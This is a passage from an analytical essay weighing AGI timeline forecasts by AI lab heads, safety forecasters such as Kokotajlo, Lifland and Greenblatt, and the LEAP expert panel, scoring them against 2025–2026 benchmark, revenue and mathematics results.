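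A more serious limitation is that benchmarks mostly test work that is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that harder-to-check tasks may not have had the same speed-up. So the index refutes the claim that AI had stopped improving, but it doesn't show whether reasoning skills were carrying over to messy work.

### How far to trust insiders

The best reason to give lab heads' dates some weight is that they have usually seen models and experiments that outsiders haven't. They may know how much training on code improves a model at other work, which 80,000 Hours still didn't know in July 2026. But a date based on inside knowledge doesn't always last. Kokotajlo moved his even-odds date from 2029 to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022. He kept it there until February 2025, when an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, persuaded him to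 move it to 2028.

Insiders also struggle to share what they know. After interviewing the people responsible for the jump in Mythos's abilities, Anthropic attributed it to human research rather than to help from AI. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company as calling the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". It gave more detail only to external reviewers.

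An early date helps a company raise money and hire researchers who hope to be there when AGI arrives. It also strengthens a case for government action, and both Amodei's essay on chip exports and Anthropic's letter to the White House paired a date with policy recommendations. But safety forecasters have policy aims too. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes proposals for regulation, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Anyone who discounts Amodei's date because he wants government action has the same reason to discount Kokotajlo's.

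Sincere people can also influence one another. In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates because he thought people who go into AI or AI safety are more likely to believe them. By mid-2024 he had moved his own date from 2038 to 2035, at least partly, he recalls, because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. An employee of an AI company probably spends even more time with such people.

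Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) write in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that some company researchers they respect expected automated AI research sooner than the three forecasters did, and repeated this in private. The forecasters "don't put too much weight on such claims", because many other researchers expect it later. They still give the claims some weight, because if nobody at the companies thought an early date possible, that would be a good reason to rule it out.

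Hearing such a forecast should change our estimate less than hearing none would, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we give a milestone a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2029. If it will arrive by then, there is a 98 percent chance that some insiders expect it to. If it won't, there is still an 80 percent chance that some do. Hearing from them would raise our estimate only to about 34 percent, while hearing from none would cut it to about 4 percent. Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed with a reader who suggested that their forecasts had a low but non-zero sensitivity to opinion inside the labs.

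Greenblatt gave little weight to the date Anthropic's leaders predicted. If his 6 percent were a weighted average of the company's 50 percent and his own estimate, the company's figure could have a weight of at most 12 percent, even if his own estimate were zero. One reason for his doubt was Amodei's forecast about code, which Greenblatt had checked for Redwood Research. He also knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later.

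He was willing to give much more weight to a precise claim about the present. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that employees in a survey had put the productivity gain from Mythos at about four times. Greenblatt took up the claim in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He read it as meaning that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. If that was true, he would expect an AI company to be able to do without its human programmers in about 1.3 years instead of 4. He estimated how much faster AI as a whole would progress with

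speed of progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

where L is how many times faster the staff work. The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and the final third is progress from bigger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. With L = 4, AI progresses about 1.75 times as fast. But Greenblatt's own guess for L was about 1.55, which gives only 1.18. He thought employees who had considered the question carefully would also say something closer to 1.5 than 4, and he complained that Anthropic hadn't published what it asked them.

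A reader of the LessWrong copy suspected that no survey would ever satisfy Greenblatt. He replied that he also talked to Anthropic employees and used the model himself. That is a fair answer, but readers can't check his private conversations or the survey.

METR's November estimate makes the survey look more plausible. If AI was making Anthropic's progress about 70 percent faster, Greenblatt's formula implies that staff were working nearly four times as fast. But METR's estimate was uncertain, and it described October, after six more months of improvement.

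### Earlier dates again in 2026

By early 2026, forecasters were bringing their dates forward again. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had said in October 2025 that AI agents were "slop" and would take a decade to get right. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. The main change in between was Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers could leave to do substantial projects on its own. As far as 80,000 Hours could tell, nobody had solved continual learning or any of the other supposed obstacles. More training had made models reliable enough to get through a long series of steps.

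In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for an "automated coder" earlier. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had better measurements from METR, and they now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5 months.

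Kokotajlo also changed what he thought an automated coder would need to do. His earlier threshold was success at 80 percent of tasks that take a person three years, and he cut the three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new pace. So roughly a third of his shift may have come from his impression of one model, or somewhat less if later doublings go faster, as he expects.

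Others also shortened their timelines. Greenblatt nearly doubled his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. According to Redwood Research's post on that change, Ajeya Cotra put even odds on a similar milestone by early 2030, about a year earlier than Greenblatt's even-odds date. Rob Wiblin, who wrote both 80,000 Hours essays, shortened his timelines by about a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who works for the US government, wrote in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. He thought forecasters no longer had strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon and were "flying blind".

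Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to depend less on time horizons, since METR was running out of hard enough tasks and nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If the speed-up is u now, an automated coder needs U, and the gain above 1 doubles every d months, the remaining time is

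t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. The table keeps his requirement and counts from mid-August 2026.

| Speed-up now | Where it comes from | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR study | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research work | 5 months | August 2028 |
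| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's April survey | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | The same survey | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

If Kokotajlo had believed Anthropic's employees about the current speed-up, his date on this simple model would have been eight months earlier. He suspected they overestimated it, but pointed out that a constant bias wouldn't explain why their estimates had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After allowing for the unusual jump with Mythos, he got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. He settled on five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

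In August, the forecasters moved their overall dates only slightly earlier but became somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo was struck that he got about the same answer from extrapolating time horizons, programmers' speed-up and company revenue. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the group admitted it might have favoured numbers that fitted its existing views.

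The August forecasts also differ from the earlier ones in assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group had previously been unclear about whether it allowed for government intervention or other delays. If companies slow down deliberately, as Anthropic has begun to, AGI could arrive later than these dates without the forecasts being wrong.

### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's dissent

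Patel had been one of the most influential advocates of later dates. In June 2025 he published an essay on his podcast's website arguing that AGI wasn't imminent because models couldn't keep learning on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) cited the companies' own behaviour as evidence against early dates. They were paying other firms to build exercises that taught AI models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that if the companies were close to building something that learned like a person, they wouldn't need to teach it these skills one at a time.

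The argument is weaker if a model can help invent a better learner than itself. AI research depends heavily on programming, which companies have trained models to do very well, and a good enough automated researcher might solve continual learning.

On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

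In July, Wiblin had drawn almost the opposite lesson from mathematics. He expected AI to become superhuman at it because answers are easy to check, so he paid more attention to cafés and shops. But he was writing before most of the year's biggest mathematical results, and was slightly surprised that AI hadn't achieved more. For AI research, Patel's comparison with mathematics seems better than one with a café, since both fields benefit from new ideas and don't involve dealing with suppliers. His comparison is less useful for judging whether AI will match experts in every field by 2030.

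Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. He used to work at Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so he would have a commercial reason to give an early date. In 2025 he and his co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, told Patel that AGI was still three decades away. People at Mechanize can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still give late dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that they differ from Lifland largely because they trust benchmarks less as a guide to how close human-level AI is.

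Even so, Erdil's dates have moved much earlier. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, about 15 years sooner than his earlier forecast of three decades if both refer to roughly the same event. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert. After GPT-5, Greenblatt had given only a 15 percent chance that AI research would be automated by the same deadline, though that is an easier milestone.

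## The lab heads' forecasts scored against expert panels and events

Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't reach their dates independently. In 2025 a much larger group, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), expected far slower progress than the lab heads did. AI progress then exceeded most of the panel's forecasts that we can already check, though none of these was about AGI itself.

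### What the panel expected

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts that includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at the leading AI companies. Members of the public and "superforecasters" answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Monthly surveys began in June 2025, and the project will last three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

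For many questions, panellists give a middle estimate, a low figure they think the outcome has a 75 percent chance of exceeding, and a high figure they think it has a 25 percent chance of exceeding. The "median expert" is the median of the panellists' middle estimates. In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024, and gave a 75 percent chance that the share would be at least 9 percent.

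In November 2025 the institute published its first results. It interpreted the lab heads as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the panel rejected such early dates. Panellists who worked in industry gave much the same forecasts as economists and think-tank staff, so the lab heads' dates weren't simply what people with technical knowledge believed.

One of the figures that journalists and forum writers could most easily quote from this report was wrong. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, the scenario closest to the lab heads' claims. But they had actually asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a panellist thinks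 that 90 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and that 20 percent would choose it even if it weren't. If p is her probability of rapid progress, her answer should be

0.9 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

For this to equal 23 percent, p must be about 4 percent. If she thinks only 5 percent would wrongly choose "rapid", p is 21 percent. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, so we don't know what the answers mean. The institute corrected the wording but defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes.

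The panel's dates for AGI are better evidence of how far its forecasts were from the lab heads'. In a survey in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected a majority of the panel to agree that such a system existed by 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

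The experts' even-odds date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave only an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, their 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 falls to about 20 percent, and their even-odds date moves to around 2057. Hassabis gave AGI even odds by 2030. Part of the gap comes from the definition. A system that OpenAI used only internally wouldn't count, for example, and a majority of experts might take a while to agree about a system that did. But these differences would hardly add up to 25 years.

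### Benchmarks and revenue in 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He found that those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only slightly so.

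| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems with known answers | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026. Median LEAP expert: 75 percent by 2030 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Median LEAP expert: 14 percent in 2026. Todd: 23 percent | 53 percent by the end of 2025, by Todd's count |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026, by Todd's count |
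| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |

The largest miss was on FrontierMath. Only 23 percent of LEAP's experts had a middle estimate of 90 percent or more for 2030, and models passed that level in 2026. Todd had expected 97 percent in 2030. Of the formal forecasts he scored, three had outcomes within the ranges he had given, and two were much too slow. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

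The time-horizon forecasts covered only eight months, so they show the mistake more clearly. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December. That implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's average since 2019. Doubling every four months, as Kokotajlo was by then assuming, would bring the horizon to about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while some panellists were still answering. Todd dates the result to April, presumably because the model came out then.

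Todd says he made the same mistake in early 2025. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A model that improves from 2 to 4 percent has doubled its score, and similar progress should take a score of 10 percent to about 20, not 12.

The programming result is less impressive than it looks in percentages because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, which the median expert hadn't expected until the end of 2030. It solved five problems, while earlier models had solved at most one each and three between them. The institute still concluded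 that its experts were substantially underestimating progress, and noted that they had also done so on three older benchmarks.

Forecasters predicted 2025 more accurately than 2026. In another survey, which Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for the top FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the best model got 40.7. Respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but close on a test of AI research engineering. Todd's ranking doesn't hold on every question. In LEAP's 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to complete 8-hour tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected.

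### How fast AI 2027 was

*AI 2027* seemed extreme to many people when it came out in April 2025. Todd now considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. He took that range from the scenario's own team, who compare how long each development took with how long they had expected it to take. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the pace at about 65 percent in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They raised this to about 75 percent in July, and Lifland and colleagues gave the range of 70 to 90 percent in August.

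The results behind the average vary widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, above the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72 to only 74.5 percent by mid-2025, below the forecast of 85 percent. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months after the forecast date of June.

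The result also depends on how the authors count. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave them 58 to 66 percent, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the scenario's pace if that pace came from a central run of their model, or 0.66 times if it came from their originally published curve, which contained an error.

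In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027. If progress, measured from April 2025, continues at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, full automation of programming arrives between March and October 2027, and superintelligence between spring 2028 and spring 2029. In February the authors expected the pace to drop as companies ran short of chips and staff, unless AI sped up the research enough to compensate.

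By November the forecasters thought AI was speeding up progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is right, the speed-up was already as large as the one their scenario had placed five months later. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 percent chance. Their scenario had been somewhat too fast, but if METR's estimate is right, this later forecast was much too slow.

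They reacted strongly. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human researchers by 2029. All of the forecasters now expected this in 2027 if companies didn't deliberately slow down, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Those odds are close to Amodei's even odds for February 2028. But the forecasters relied on METR's report more than on any other evidence, and if its estimate proves too high, their dates will probably move later.

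### Navier–Stokes and Riemann

Almost nobody predicted how well AI would do at unsolved mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and people had solved only one at the time of the survey.

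LEAP asked experts a similar question in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). A quarter of the experts put the 2040 figure above 81 percent, and another quarter below 30. These forecasts are much more optimistic than 2054, but the bar was lower because substantial help from AI also counted. AI had also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which may have changed some minds.

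In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. The same day, Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

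Both results meet LEAP's condition, the first 15 months before the end of 2027. The median expert, who had given a 10 percent chance, lost about 2.3 bits compared with someone who had given even odds by that date. Todd, who had given 7 percent, lost about 2.8 bits and called his estimate "woefully off". The score can't show whether 10 percent was unreasonable, because events with a 10 percent chance do happen. The median of 2054 is harder to excuse.

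Whether an event counts as an AI success can depend on how the forecasting question is worded. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which is still open, covers only a solution by an AI "operating independently", with the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. As of June 2026, the median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count because he guided the search himself, though he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

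Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The gap was small in mathematics, where answers are unusually easy to check. This counts against dismissing benchmark scores as a guide to real research.

Altman didn't predict this either. Former Google head Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who did, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Other forecasts were too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one that gave a 60 percent chance of AI solving a Millennium problem during 2025.

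### Todd's rule for company leaders

Todd suggests a correction for the leaders' optimism. If you had assumed that what they said would happen in six months would take six to eighteen months, he writes, "you'd have done pretty well".

Altman's forecast about agents fits the rule. He wrote in January 2025 that they might join the workforce that year. That allowed just under twelve months, so by the rule they should have joined between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". If that counts as joining the workforce, it took around 15 months. The rule also fits Amodei's forecast about code, which probably came true within eleven months instead of six.

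The rule looks set to fail for Musk. In June 2025 he said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year, within about six months. The rule allows eighteen months, until December 2026, which is only a few weeks away. Musk did announce in November that superintelligence had arrived, but OpenAI's agents, presumably unlike its human engineers, were still failing most of the company's complex inference coding tasks that month.

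Altman knew about agents OpenAI was about to release, and Amodei could see how much code Claude was already writing. Musk was talking about AI overtaking people at everything, and no company had a product close to that. So the rule seems to work for things a company is already building, and we shouldn't expect it to work as well for AGI. The rule also fails in the opposite direction for Altman's forecast that big discoveries might come in 2028, since the Navier–Stokes solution came more than a year earlier.

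The rule is too vague to be much use for longer forecasts. Anthropic's window for powerful AI was 19 to 24 months away when the company announced it in March 2025. If we multiply those times by one to three, powerful AI should arrive between October 2026 and March 2031. If we instead read Todd as adding up to a year, the latest date is March 2028. The two readings agree for a six-month forecast but differ by three years here, and Todd's evidence covers only eighteen months, so we can't use it to choose between them.

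The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes AI forecasters look much worse than Todd does. By September 2026 the site had settled five prominent forecasts and judged only one correct, a gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Altman's forecast about agents, Amodei's 90 percent forecast, and an earlier forecast by Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both scoring methods are fair, but the Ledger's treats a forecast that was a few months early the same as one that may be years early. Todd's is more useful for planning because it shows how large the errors were.

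### Where the slower forecasters were right

Todd was a LEAP panellist and had published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he was partly scoring his own forecasts. He reports his misses prominently, but he also chose which forecasts to include, and most of them concern benchmarks and revenue, where progress has been easiest to see.

Neither of these is AGI. A model can score 94 percent on FrontierMath without being able to run a café, and revenue depends on what customers will pay as well as on what AI can do. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. He had himself written that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". The lack of large effects doesn't refute the lab heads, since most of their definitions of AGI are about ability, but it does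 count against anyone who took "a few years away" to mean that the economy would already look different.

LEAP's experts seem to have treated the benchmark results as only modest evidence about AI's wider effects. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. That is a small change for people whose forecasts had been so far off, though they answered before the mathematics results and METR's report on Anthropic. If they still give similar answers after those, it will be harder to defend the experts as merely cautious.

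The lab heads' forecasts are hard to score because they rarely answer questions like LEAP's, which specify a date and ask for a probability. One of the more checkable predictions of 2025 came from a journalist, Kevin Roose of The New York Times, who expected at least one company to claim that it had built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Even this is hard to settle, because Altman said OpenAI had "basically" built AGI and then took it back. Hassabis's even odds for 2030 and Amodei's for February 2028 are clearer than most, but we won't learn much from either forecast alone. On a logarithmic score, even odds come out one bit worse than a perfect forecast whether or not AGI arrives by the date.
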